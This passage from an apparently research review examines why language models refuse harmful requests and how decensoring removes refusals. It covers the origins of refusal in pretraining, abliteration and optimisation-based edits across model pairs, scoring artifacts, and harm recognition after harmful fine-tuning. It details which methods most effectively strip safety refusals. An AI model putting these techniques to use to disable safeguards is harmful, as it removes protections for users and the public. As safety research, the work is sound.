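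On their own, the selected groups of neurons refused every harmful request in another test set, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The search used examples of refusals to decide which neurons to keep, which is itself a kind of training. A group that refused every request, harmful or not, would also score 100% on this test. Separate searches of the same model found groups that shared only 26% of their neurons on average, so there is no single correct group to find.

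Yu and colleagues also followed Llama 3 through safety training. After several steps, the group they found overlapped by about 60% with the base model's group. Some of that overlap comes from their method, which started each search from the previous group.

Their training experiment is more informative. They restricted safety training to the neurons they had found in the base model, and compared this with training an equally large random group. Averaged over four runs, Llama gave harmful answers to 5.5% of HarmBench requests after training on the selected neurons and 20.3% after training on random ones. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Safety training can evidently build on whatever produces refusals in a base model. Ordinary post-training can change any weight, though, so it does not necessarily do so.

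### How the opening of a reply changes a base model's refusals

A base model can refuse or comply with the same request depending on how its reply starts. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured this in Olmo 3 7B, a base model with public training data, using 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording. They supplied the first few tokens of each reply, let the model write the rest, and had a judge label refusals and harmful content separately.

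| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay," after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |

The two "Okay" openings differ only in the punctuation and spacing before the word, yet harmful replies fell from 42.4% to 0.2% with no change to the model's weights. Refusals account for only part of that fall. With the blank line, the model did not refuse about 18% of the unsafe requests, but the judge found harmful content in only 1% of those replies. The 42.4% figure also overstates how often the model gave real help, because the label "harmful" covered replies that only repeated the request or began to comply.

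The training data probably explains this. Late in pretraining, Olmo's developers added reasoning traces, texts in which another model works through a problem before answering it, and 83% of these begin with "Okay". When a blank line came before "Okay", Olmo's internal state closely resembled its state on those traces. Olmo then discussed the request before answering, and its replies averaged about 600 tokens. When only a space came before "Okay", the resemblance soon faded and replies averaged about 140 tokens.

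The resemblance does not prove that the traces caused the refusals, but Wang and colleagues showed that editing such data can give a word this kind of influence. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the late training text and retrained the model. Starting a reply with "Chicken" after a full stop and a blank line then gave 37.2% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited text. They did not repeat this experiment for refusal. In two Qwen3 base models, starting a reply with "Okay" after a blank line lowered refusals of unsafe requests, so the word does not affect all models as it does Olmo.

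Training can change a model's refusal rate just by changing how often it uses each opening. Suppose Olmo used only the two "Okay" openings, each half the time. It would refuse 0.5 × 81.9% + 0.5 × 38.3% = 60.1% of unsafe requests. If training made it use the blank-line version 90% of the time, the rate would rise to 77.5%, even though the refusal rate after each opening would stay the same.

The thin-layer view and the pretraining view can therefore both be partly right. Post-training may work mainly by changing which openings are likely, as Qi and colleagues argue, while pretraining supplies what follows them. Their base models, for example, nearly always refused after an apology. Even when Olmo was not given an apology to continue, "I'm sorry" ranked sixth among its most likely openings for unsafe requests, but it was not in the top 20 for harmless ones.

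### Assistant transcripts in pretraining data

A base model that refuses requests may have learned to do so from chatbot replies in its pretraining data. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted large numbers of its replies online, including refusals, and later web collections included them. Wang and colleagues gathered 1,800 documents from Olmo's training mixes with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base model answered one harmful request with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which is typical chatbot wording, although it was given no opening words to continue.

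Developers also shape pretraining text deliberately. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to filter and write some of the pretraining data for Qwen2, and mixed in examples of instructions. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe material. Filtering might encourage refusal, because deleting harmful answers makes refusals a larger share of the remaining replies to harmful requests.

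Peng and colleagues suggest that safety filtering or safety examples in the pretraining data may explain the refusals of the base models they tested. Such data can make a base model harder to attack. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to as little as 1.01%, before any fine-tuning. The 97.5% refusal rate of Qwen3.5's base model may therefore be due more to Alibaba's choice of data than to anything a model would learn from ordinary human writing.

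Models trained on older text offer a partial check. LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT's release, and its other sources, such as books and code, probably contained few chatbot refusals. The model still refused about half the harmful requests in the 2024 test. Pythia 12B, whose training text dates from 2020, refused 13%. It refused all the harmful requests when the researchers introduced the conversation as one with a helpful and polite assistant, although the introduction did not mention refusing.

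These models show that a base model can learn to decline harmful requests without having seen ChatGPT's refusals, but not that it learns the same kind of refusal. LLaMA 1 tended to refuse bluntly and briefly, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding LLaMA 1's own refusal direction to its internal state often made it claim that it did not understand or could not help. Many of Pythia's refusals were of this sort too. People often write online that they can't help because they don't know how, so a model could pick up such replies without learning that anyone objects to harm.

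However, incompetence cannot explain all of LLaMA 1's refusals. The three base models refused an average of 3% of harmless requests, so LLaMA 1 can have refused at most about a tenth of them, but it refused half of the harmful ones. It must have responded to some difference between the two sets, which could have been harm or unusual subject matter. The evidence is weaker for Pythia, whose output was often nonsense, because a refusal rate of 100% on harmful requests means little without a rate for harmless ones.

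LLaMA 1 also differed internally from the newer models. Removing its refusal direction did not significantly reduce its refusals, so they may not depend on any single direction. The lack of chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data could explain this difference, but LLaMA 1 was also less capable than Gemma 2, and developers had changed their training methods in other ways by the time of Gemma 2. To isolate the effect of transcripts, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without them.

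Whether a base model learned to refuse from novels or from chatbot transcripts does not matter for explaining leftover refusals, because the tendency existed before post-training either way. But if transcripts are the main source, the explanation should apply better to recent models than to older ones. A defender of the thin-layer view could also say that developers now apply part of the layer earlier.

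### What the view predicts for decensored models

Decensoring seems to do more than strip away post-training, since decensored versions of Llama 3 8B refused far less often than the base model. Yu and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 48% for the base model. Arditi and colleagues found that the chat version refused 1% of harmful requests after they removed its refusal direction, and none after they fine-tuned it on 243 harmful examples. The two groups used different requests and counted refusals differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

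The evidence that seemed to favour the pretraining view helps to explain this result. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the base model's refusals depended on the same direction as the chat version's. If the two share a direction, abliteration removes both, so a behaviour can originate in pretraining and still be easy to remove.

Post-training also teaches models to comply. Researchers made Vicuna by training LLaMA 1 on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Abliteration had not stopped the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing, but Vicuna stopped refusing when researchers removed the refusal direction computed from Vicuna itself. If the base model's refusals had still been intact in Vicuna, they should have reappeared. Training on mostly helpful conversations had apparently overridden them, and removing the refusal direction did not undo that training.

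These results are consistent with a narrower version of the view, in which some refusals learned in pretraining depend on something other than the main refusal direction, so abliteration misses them. If so, models whose base versions refuse more should generally keep more refusals after the same edit. An abliterated Qwen3.5, for example, should refuse more than an abliterated Ministral 3. The surviving refusals should also be worded like the base model's. Joad and colleagues found that the refusals that survived best in Gemma were mostly those in which the model says it can't do something or needs more information. LLaMA 1 and Pythia gave similar replies, which hints at such a resemblance. But those Gemma refusals also answered different types of request from the others, so the type of request, rather than pretraining, could explain why they survived.

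The most direct test would compare refusals request by request. Suppose a base model refuses 48 of 100 harmful requests and its decensored chat version refuses 20. If the two sets were unrelated, the base model would also refuse about 10 of those 20. If the surviving refusals all came from pretraining, it would refuse close to all 20. The overlap could also be high because some requests are so blatant that almost any model refuses them, so researchers would also need to compare the 20 with the refusals of unrelated base models. If the pretraining view is right, the 20 should match the refusals of the model's own base version more closely than those of the unrelated models.

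Peng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested base models but reported only overall refusal rates, which cannot show whether a decensored version refuses the same requests as its base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closer to a request-by-request comparison. It examines 12 models, made by post-training each of three base models four separate times, and reports that models from different pretraining runs refuse different prompts. This suggests that something fixed before post-training affects which requests a model later refuses. But these were ordinary chat models, not decensored ones, and the three base models shared one data recipe, so the differences between them probably came from chance variation in training rather than from the content of the text.

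## Does leftover refusal show resistance or an incomplete edit?

All three explanations treat the refusals that survive decensoring as evidence of how the model works. Those refusals are good evidence only if a better edit would also have left them. If a model still refuses because the editor found a poor direction or stopped too early, the leftover refusals reflect flaws in the edit, and there may be nothing about the model to explain.

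One edit of one model isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Young applied several removal methods to each of ten models under the same rules. The aim was to test a report by the developer of one newer method that removing refusal directions had become "woefully inadequate" on the latest models.

### Five pairs of models

Young compared five pairs of chat models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. Two pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and one each from Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Mistral Small. The newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

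Young edited each model with three methods that remove one or more refusal directions, and used a fourth such method on the smaller Qwen pair. Young also applied an optimisation-based edit to each model, which makes parts of the network respond to harmful requests much as they do to harmless ones, without identifying a refusal direction. Every method had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much it could disturb the model's replies to harmless requests. Young kept the attempt within that limit that left the fewest refusals on a small development set. The judge model WildGuard then labelled the edited models' replies to 972 held-out harmful requests.

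| Pair (older → newer) | Refused before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77% → 90% | 31% → 42% | 6% → 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88% → 89% | 61% → 66% | 27% → 1% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83% → 84% | 21% → 58% | 13% → 11% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 56% → 74% | 14% → 13% | 5% → 4% |
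| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72% → 88% | 25% → 42% | 5% → 19% |

After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After the optimisation-based edit, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. In each of the four larger pairs, at least one method left the newer model with no more refusals than the older one.

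After one direction-based edit, OLMo-2 refused 3.6% of the requests and Olmo-3.1 refused 65.0%. After the optimisation-based edit, Olmo-3.1 refused slightly fewer requests than OLMo-2. Anyone who had tested only direction-based edits on the pair would therefore have concluded that the Allen Institute had made refusal much harder to remove.

The contrast is even larger in Gemma-4. The model refused 89.3% of requests before one direction-based edit and 90.1% after it. After the optimisation-based edit, it refused 0.6%, or six of 972. Making the failed edit slightly stronger would not have fixed it, because in the search that produced it, refusals on the development set stayed at 98% or more until the edit disturbed the model over thirty times as much as the limit allowed. Other researchers have attributed similar failures in Gemma-3 to a few enormous values in the model's internal state. These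 values dominate the averages, so the difference between the averages may have little to do with refusal. Young did not test whether this happened in Gemma-4.

The optimisation-based edit is not always stronger, however. In Qwen3.8 it left 40% of requests refused, while one of the direction-based edits left 14%. The most effective of these edits for each model left 4% to 27% of requests refused in the older models, with the older Gemma the highest, and 1% to 18% in the newer ones. By this measure, newer models are not reliably harder to decensor.

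### Refusals before the edit

A newer model may keep more refusals after an edit because it had more to begin with. Before any edit, the newer models in the Mistral pair and both Qwen pairs had refusal rates 13 to 18 points higher than their predecessors. After direction-based edits, the newer Qwen models still refused more often than the older ones, but subtracting the original difference nearly eliminates that gap. The same subtraction puts the newer Mistral model 19 points below its predecessor. It changes almost nothing for the OLMo pair, because the two original models refused about equally often.

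Subtraction corrects only crudely for differences in how often the models originally refused. An edit that halves refusals lowers the rate by 45 points in a model that refused 90% of requests, but by only 30 points in one that refused 60%. Young therefore also calculated the share of original refusals that each edited model kept, which is half for both models in this example. After direction-based edits, this share was 43 points higher for Olmo-3.1 than for OLMo-2, with a 95% interval of 26 to 61 points. In the other pairs, the change ranged from −7 to +14 points, and every interval included zero.

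### The choice of test requests

Four public test sets supplied 772 of the 972 requests. The other 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection that Young had compiled. In the Gemma pair, the two sources gave opposite answers. After direction-based edits, Gemma-4 refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than Gemma-2 did, but 6.8 points fewer of the public ones. Weighting each figure by its number of requests gives the overall difference:

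(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7

The small overall increase in the Gemma pair therefore came entirely from the code requests and would have disappeared if the test had included half as many of them. The OLMo increase is much more robust because it appeared in both sources, at 45.2 points on the public requests and 4.8 on the code requests.

The Gemma result also weakens any general ranking of subjects, because which ones seem most resistant can depend on the method as well as the model. Refusals about cybercrime were among the easiest to remove in GLM-5.3-Flash and in the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues edited. In Gemma-4, these refusals survived direction-based edits far better than in Gemma-2, but the optimisation-based edit removed nearly all of them.

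### Chance differences between edits

Each method searches for a good edit partly at random, so running it twice on the same model gives different results. Young repeated all ten edits of the smaller Qwen pair with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. The optimisation-based edit left 14 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one in the first run, but no difference in the second.

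From these repeats, Young estimated that the refusal rate after an edit has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points from run to run. A comparison of two edited models varies more, because chance affects both of them:

√(9.2² + 9.2²) ≈ 13

By the usual rule of thumb, a difference between an older and a newer model should exceed twice this, or about 26 points, to be treated as meaningful. Only five of the 16 comparisons in the four larger pairs exceeded that threshold.

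Chance probably has less effect on rates near 0% or 100% than on rates near 50%. When Young allowed for this, the only difference between an older and a newer model that still stood out from chance variation was the OLMo increase, averaged over the direction-based methods. Even that increase could be due to chance if the true variation is at the top of the estimated range. The estimate comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and Young had to assume that larger models vary as much.

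Few studies of leftover refusals repeat their edits, so this variation matters beyond Young's ten models. Shi and colleagues edited GLM-5.3-Flash using different numbers of directions. If edits of that model vary as much, chance could explain much of the difference between their results, but not why the model still refused at least a fifth of the test requests after every edit.

### Normalisation layers that let refusal back in

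The design of a network can also make an edit less effective. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to keep their entries within a workable range. In the Gemma and OLMo models that Young tested, the output of each part that the edit changes passes through such a layer before it reaches the residual stream. The layer divides the output by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a separate learned factor. The multiplication, unlike the division, can restore a direction that the edit has removed.

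In the earlier invented example, the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If an edited part of the network outputs (0.8, 2, −0.6), the dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the edit has worked. But if the learned factors are 2, 1 and 1, the output becomes (1.6, 2, −0.6). Its dot product with r is then 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48, so some of the refusal direction returns to the residual stream.

Young corrected one of the direction-based methods for this leak and applied it again to the four Gemma and OLMo models. Refusal rates fell in all four, with the largest drop in Gemma-4, from 40.4% to 20.5%. But the corrected edit also damaged Gemma-4, lowering its average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions by 21 points, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in refusals came from closing the leak.

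The correction lowered Olmo-3.1's refusals only from 65.0% to 57.5%, so the leak explains little of that model's apparent resistance to this method. Young did not correct the other two direction-based methods, and a leak may still inflate their results.

### Public releases that refuse less

The clearest evidence that Young's edits were incomplete comes from edited versions of some of the same models that other people had already published. Young tested eight public abliterated releases of five of the models, and four of them refused less often than Young's best main edit of the same model. For Qwen3.8, the best public release refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best main edit. For Olmo-3.1, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%.

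The average test scores of these releases stayed within one point of the originals', so lost ability does not explain their lost refusals. However, their answers to harmless requests had drifted further from the original models' answers than those of Young's best edits had. Young's limit on disturbance may therefore have excluded some of the more effective edits. In the search for an optimisation-based edit of Qwen3.8, doubling the limit would have cut refusals on the development set from 63 in 100 to 21. But for one direction-based method on Olmo-3.1, doubling it made no difference, and 84 refusals in 100 remained.

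Young therefore treats the study's refusal rates as upper bounds. They measure the refusal that remained after a fixed amount of effort, and more effort, or a different kind, may remove much more of it.

Removing a single direction can also leave very little refusal for the three explanations to account for. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning damages safety, used abliteration as a check on its methods. The unedited models refused 92–99% of harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction at every layer cut this to 2–6% on held-out requests, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

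### Self-repair

Even an edit that completely removes its target could leave some refusals if other parts of the network make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a language model with seven billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different statement, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

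When a layer was removed, one later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late components that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that had contributed 10 points to the score lowered it by only about 3. On average, the compensation was never complete.

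If refusal works this way, some leftover refusals show real resistance, because the model would keep refusing even after the edit had removed everything it was meant to remove. But abliteration limits self-repair more than this experiment did. McGrath and colleagues disabled one layer, and the others could still supply the same information. Abliteration is meant to stop every layer from writing along the refusal direction, so later layers would have to compensate along a different one. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, another became weaker in later layers, which is closer to the opposite of self-repair.

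Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. In their account, some components already work against the component that researchers remove. Once it is gone, they have less to work against, and their contribution to the answer rises. The paper describes the contribution of such a component with a straight line:

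E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from the component that researchers interfere with. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the other component contributes without that signal, and γ is how much its contribution changes when λ rises by 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the other component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which opposes the answer. With the signal removed, it contributes 1, which supports the answer. A researcher who saw only these two values might think the component had started compensating for the damage, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

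Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four chat models that judged whether statements were true or false. They varied the signal's strength in steps instead of simply deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the signal, as "counterweights". They fitted lines at three strengths and used them to predict each component's contribution at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would not have produced such a steady response.

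They also point out that researchers delete components in different ways, such as setting the output to zero or to its average, and that each method corresponds to a different value of λ, often one the researcher did not choose. The amount of repair a study reports therefore depends partly on how it deletes components. The behaviour survives in either account, but a measurement of how strongly a model compensates for one kind of edit may not apply to another.

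Neither of these studies examined refusal, and Young did not measure self-repair in the ten edited models, but self-repair could account for some of the refusals that remained. Its effect seems limited, at least in the public Olmo-3.1 and Qwen3.8 releases, because those models refused no more than about one request in a hundred.

### How scoring can create or hide refusals

Some leftover refusals are artifacts of the scoring. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four free abliteration tools on 16 models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters. In eight of the models, all edited with the same tool, it found between 2 and 54 leftover refusals per 100 harmful requests. This range makes some models seem far more resistant than others.

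Zephyr, the model with only two refusals, probably refused less to begin with, because its developers had removed the safety alignment built into its training data. The two models that kept the most refusals were also the two whose replies to harmless requests had changed most. The tool had changed these models a great deal without finding an effective edit. Side effects also depended on the tool. One tool lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score on school mathematics by 18.8 points, while another raised it by 1.5.

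Young counted refusals in that comparison by searching for keywords such as "sorry" or "illegal". To check this method, Young ran both the search and a classifier on 900 replies from six abliterated models. The classifier was trained to tell refusals from disclaimers, which are warnings attached to an answer. The search flagged about 250 replies as refusals, but the classifier counted only 28 of those. The models answered 72.2% of the requests without refusing by the keyword count, and 95.7% by the classifier's.

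The gap was widest for Qwen2.5-7B. Half of its 150 replies contained a keyword, but the classifier found no refusals among them. The main comparison reported 42 refusals per 100 for this model, many of which may therefore have been answers with a warning attached. In the later study, which used different requests and a judge, four of the five edits of Qwen2.5-7B left refusal rates between 5% and 21%.

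A stricter keyword list, without general words such as "illegal", gave a total close to the classifier's (96.8% answered). But it missed 28 of the 39 replies that the classifier called refusals and flagged 18 others. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the total looked right even though most of the refusal labels were wrong.

The 2026 study found that editing makes keywords less reliable. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

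κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies to which two methods give the same label, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each method reports a refusal. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the edited models of the four larger pairs, keywords flagged 42.0% of the replies as refusals and WildGuard flagged 32.3%. They would agree by chance on 0.420 × 0.323 + 0.580 × 0.677 = 52.8% of replies. They actually agreed on 71.8%, so κ is (0.718 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.40. In the unedited models, they agreed on 92% of replies, and κ was 0.73.

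An unedited model usually apologises and stops or just answers, and a list of phrases can tell those replies apart. Edited models more often answer at length and add a warning near the end. Over full replies, keyword matching counted 8 points more refusals than the judge did, although Young had expected it to miss refusals. Over only the first 100 tokens, the two counts matched on average across models but differed by about 7 points for a typical model. In the eight public releases, keyword matching flagged 22.9% of full replies as refusals, more than three times the judge's 6.4%.

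Poor scoring can also make an edit incomplete. The searches in Young's study favoured edits that left few keywords in short replies, so they may have passed over edits that ended more refusals but left more warnings. The method that looked best on the development set was also the best on the held-out requests in only seven of 12 cases.

WildGuard makes mistakes too, and nobody has checked its labels on these edited models against human labels. A second judge agreed with it well (κ = 0.82 after editing), but two language models can make the same mistakes. The Allen Institute developed both WildGuard and the OLMo models, and it used prompts from WildGuard's training data in OLMo's post-training. This could have distorted the OLMo result, but probably not by much, because the increase after direction-based edits was still 32 points with the second judge, which is from Alibaba, compared with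 37 with WildGuard.

These errors mostly inflate the number of leftover refusals, but others hide them. When the edited models in the larger pairs gave replies that WildGuard did not label as refusals, one classifier labeled 75% of those replies harmful, and WildGuard labeled 56% harmful. The rest could include evasions, weak answers and harmless answers to borderline requests. Broken text explains little of this, since empty or repetitive replies made up at most 0.6% of any model's total in the main comparison. Deflection may explain more. In one of Khindkar and Povarova's tests on harmful requests, suppressing the harm features in a late layer cut open refusals from 100% to 75%, but 15 of those 25 points became deflections.

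### Which leftover refusals survive these checks

The refusals that direction-based edits left in Olmo-3.1 are the strongest evidence of resistance. A higher starting rate, the malicious-code requests and the choice of judge don't explain them, and they exceed the best estimate of chance variation. But they show resistance to only one kind of edit. The optimisation-based method left a refusal rate of 11%, and the best public release refused seven of 972 requests (0.7%). A judge that mistook one reply in a hundred for a refusal could account for all seven. The same error rate could account for all six refusals left in Gemma-4 by its best edit, and most of the 14 left in Qwen3.8.

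Other cases remain open. Young's main edits left at least 27% of requests refused in Gemma-2-27B and at least 18% in Qwen3.5-4B, and Young did not test public releases of either model. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the refusals about violence, sexual content and hate survived all of Shi and colleagues' edits, which removed different numbers of directions. But all of those edits were direction-based, the kind that also left the most refusals in Olmo-3.1 and Gemma-4. An optimisation-based edit of GLM-5.3-Flash, repeated with several seeds, would be a much better test of whether those refusals are hard to remove.

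The OLMo result is relevant to the three explanations mainly because the two kinds of edit had different effects. If Olmo-3.1's refusals depended on one easily found direction, direction-based edits should have removed more of them. If the refusals were too deeply rooted in pretraining for any edit to remove, the other edits should have failed as well. Both results would fit refusal that is spread over several directions. They would also fit the effect that Labunets found in a much smaller OLMo model, where training on more varied refusal openings made removing a single direction less effective. Young mentions this effect as a possible cause but did not measure whether Olmo-3.1's refusals are more varied than its predecessor's.

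## Does the model still recognise harm after it stops refusing?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to tell it apart from harmless ones and then act on the difference. Decensoring could break either step. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to see whether it still recognises harm.

On the thin-layer view, a model learns to recognise harm in pretraining, and post-training only links that recognition to refusal. Decensoring should therefore remove refusals and leave recognition about as good as the base model's. If refusal is spread over many directions, some of them may also carry information about harm, so removing them could damage recognition. Any harm signals that survive might still trigger some refusals. The pretraining view holds that the link between recognition and refusal also comes partly from pretraining, so some of that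 link should survive along with recognition.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared chat models' internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. At both points, the states for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones form two clusters. The clusters could reflect either harmfulness or refusal, because the two go together in these examples.

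Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. The model seems to represent the harm first and then its decision.

Subtracting the averages at the first point gives a harmfulness direction. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left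 it at "No". They took the unchanged answer as a sign that the refusal direction had not changed the model's judgement.

This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weak evidence about the model's judgement. The refusal direction makes negative words more likely, so it would produce "No" whatever the model's judgement. It also changed the correct answer for a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". Later work has only partly replicated the effect of the harmfulness direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that adding such a direction reversed 33% of one Qwen model's answers. For a Llama model, it reversed 23% at first but none in a repeat with a better control.

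Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal stayed largely the same. Abliteration seems to leave the signal in place too, at least until the reply begins. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that, before a small abliterated Llama model began its reply, its internal states for harmful requests were clearly distinct from those for harmless ones. During the reply, the states for the harmful requests it answered drifted towards those for harmless requests.

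### Ranking requests after harmful fine-tuning

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests this in more detail on six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 5 to 100 harmful examples. At 100 examples, refusal of harmful requests fell from over 90% to at most 6%.

The researchers trained a probe on each original model to score harmful requests higher than harmless ones, then applied it without retraining to the attacked model. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

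AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To label a request as harmful or harmless, the probe also needs a threshold, and an attack can make the threshold useless without disturbing the order. In this invented example, the attack lowers every score by 5:

| | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests | Pairs in the right order | Correct labels with a threshold of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
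| Before the attack | 9, 7, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 15 of 16 | 7 of 8 |
| After the attack | 4, 2, 1, −1 | 0, −2, −3, −4 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 8 |

The AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94, in both rows. After the attack, the probe classifies every request as harmless because no score reaches the threshold of 5.5. Moving the threshold to 0.5 would make seven of the eight labels correct again.

Something similar happened in the real models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC after the attack was between 0.892 and 0.997, depending on the layer, the number of harmful examples and the training run. Across all six models at 100 examples, it ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. But with the original threshold, in 49 of 72 cases the probe labelled at most 60% of requests correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy was lower where the attack had moved the scores further.

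This shift suggests how a model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones yet stop refusing. If later layers trigger a refusal only when the harm signal reaches a certain strength, weakening the signal for every request would end refusals without changing how requests rank by that signal. The study did not test this explanation. Resetting the probe's threshold using only harmless requests raised its accuracy on new requests from 60% to 71% on average in Llama. This partly repaired the probe but did not make the model refuse again.

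### How much of the recognition comes from safety training

The researchers tested whether an AUROC above 0.9 after an attack showed that part of the safety training had survived. They trained new probes on three base models that had never been trained to refuse, using the same input tokens. They also trained a classifier whose only input was which words each request contained.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
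|---|---|
| Words in the request | 0.834–0.846 |
| States of three base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| States of their chat versions, before any attack | 0.946–0.976 |
| States of the attacked Llama, on the requests used to train the probe | 0.892–0.997 |
| States of the attacked Llama, on new requests | 0.824–0.942 |

Safety training and the rest of post-training together raised the AUROC by only 0.026 to 0.043 over the base models, so a model that had lost all of that training could still score above 0.9. The highest figure, 0.997, is inflated because the probe had been trained on those requests. On new requests, the attacked Llama did no better than the base models, and its lowest score was barely above the 0.813 that a word classifier scored on the same requests. The comparison with the base models is rough because they had freshly trained probes and different requests. Still, the results give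 no reason to think that the attacked models kept anything from safety training. They may have kept a little, but this test could easily miss it because base models do almost as well.

Earlier work had suggested that models learn to recognise harm mostly in pretraining. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers that separated malicious from normal requests with over 95% accuracy in both base and chat models. They concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, and that post-training connects those concepts to negative words in the middle layers and then to a refusal. But their malicious requests came from public test sets and their normal ones were written by other language models, so a classifier could have relied partly on style. *Refusal Localizes* found that words alone were enough to separate two commonly paired test sets with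 an AUROC of 0.992, and it avoids much of this problem by taking both kinds of request from one collection.

Even probes that look nearly perfect may respond to wording rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on familiar data but recognised only between 0% and 43% of harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets. The researchers also rewrote harmful requests to ask for something innocent in a sentence of the same form. The probes still labelled most of these as harmful, but once the researchers paraphrased them, the probes labelled at least 83% correctly.

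Wang and colleagues reported accuracy instead of ranking, so a shifted threshold could explain some of the failure on unfamiliar data, but it wouldn't explain why paraphrasing innocent requests made such a difference. A high probe score therefore shows that a model's states differ between two sets of requests, but this difference may reflect how the instructions are phrased more than an understanding of harm.

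### Moral judgement after abliteration

Asking a model about right and wrong is a more direct test than training a probe. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice* removed the refusal direction from three chat models and compared their answers to 48 moral questions before and after:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Moral questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
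| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing but answered the moral questions about as well as before. Llama got seven more questions wrong and kept about half its refusals. Removing random directions of the same size left Llama's score at about 75%, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. Removing the direction at half strength already worsened Llama's moral judgement, though the model still refused 90% of harmful requests.

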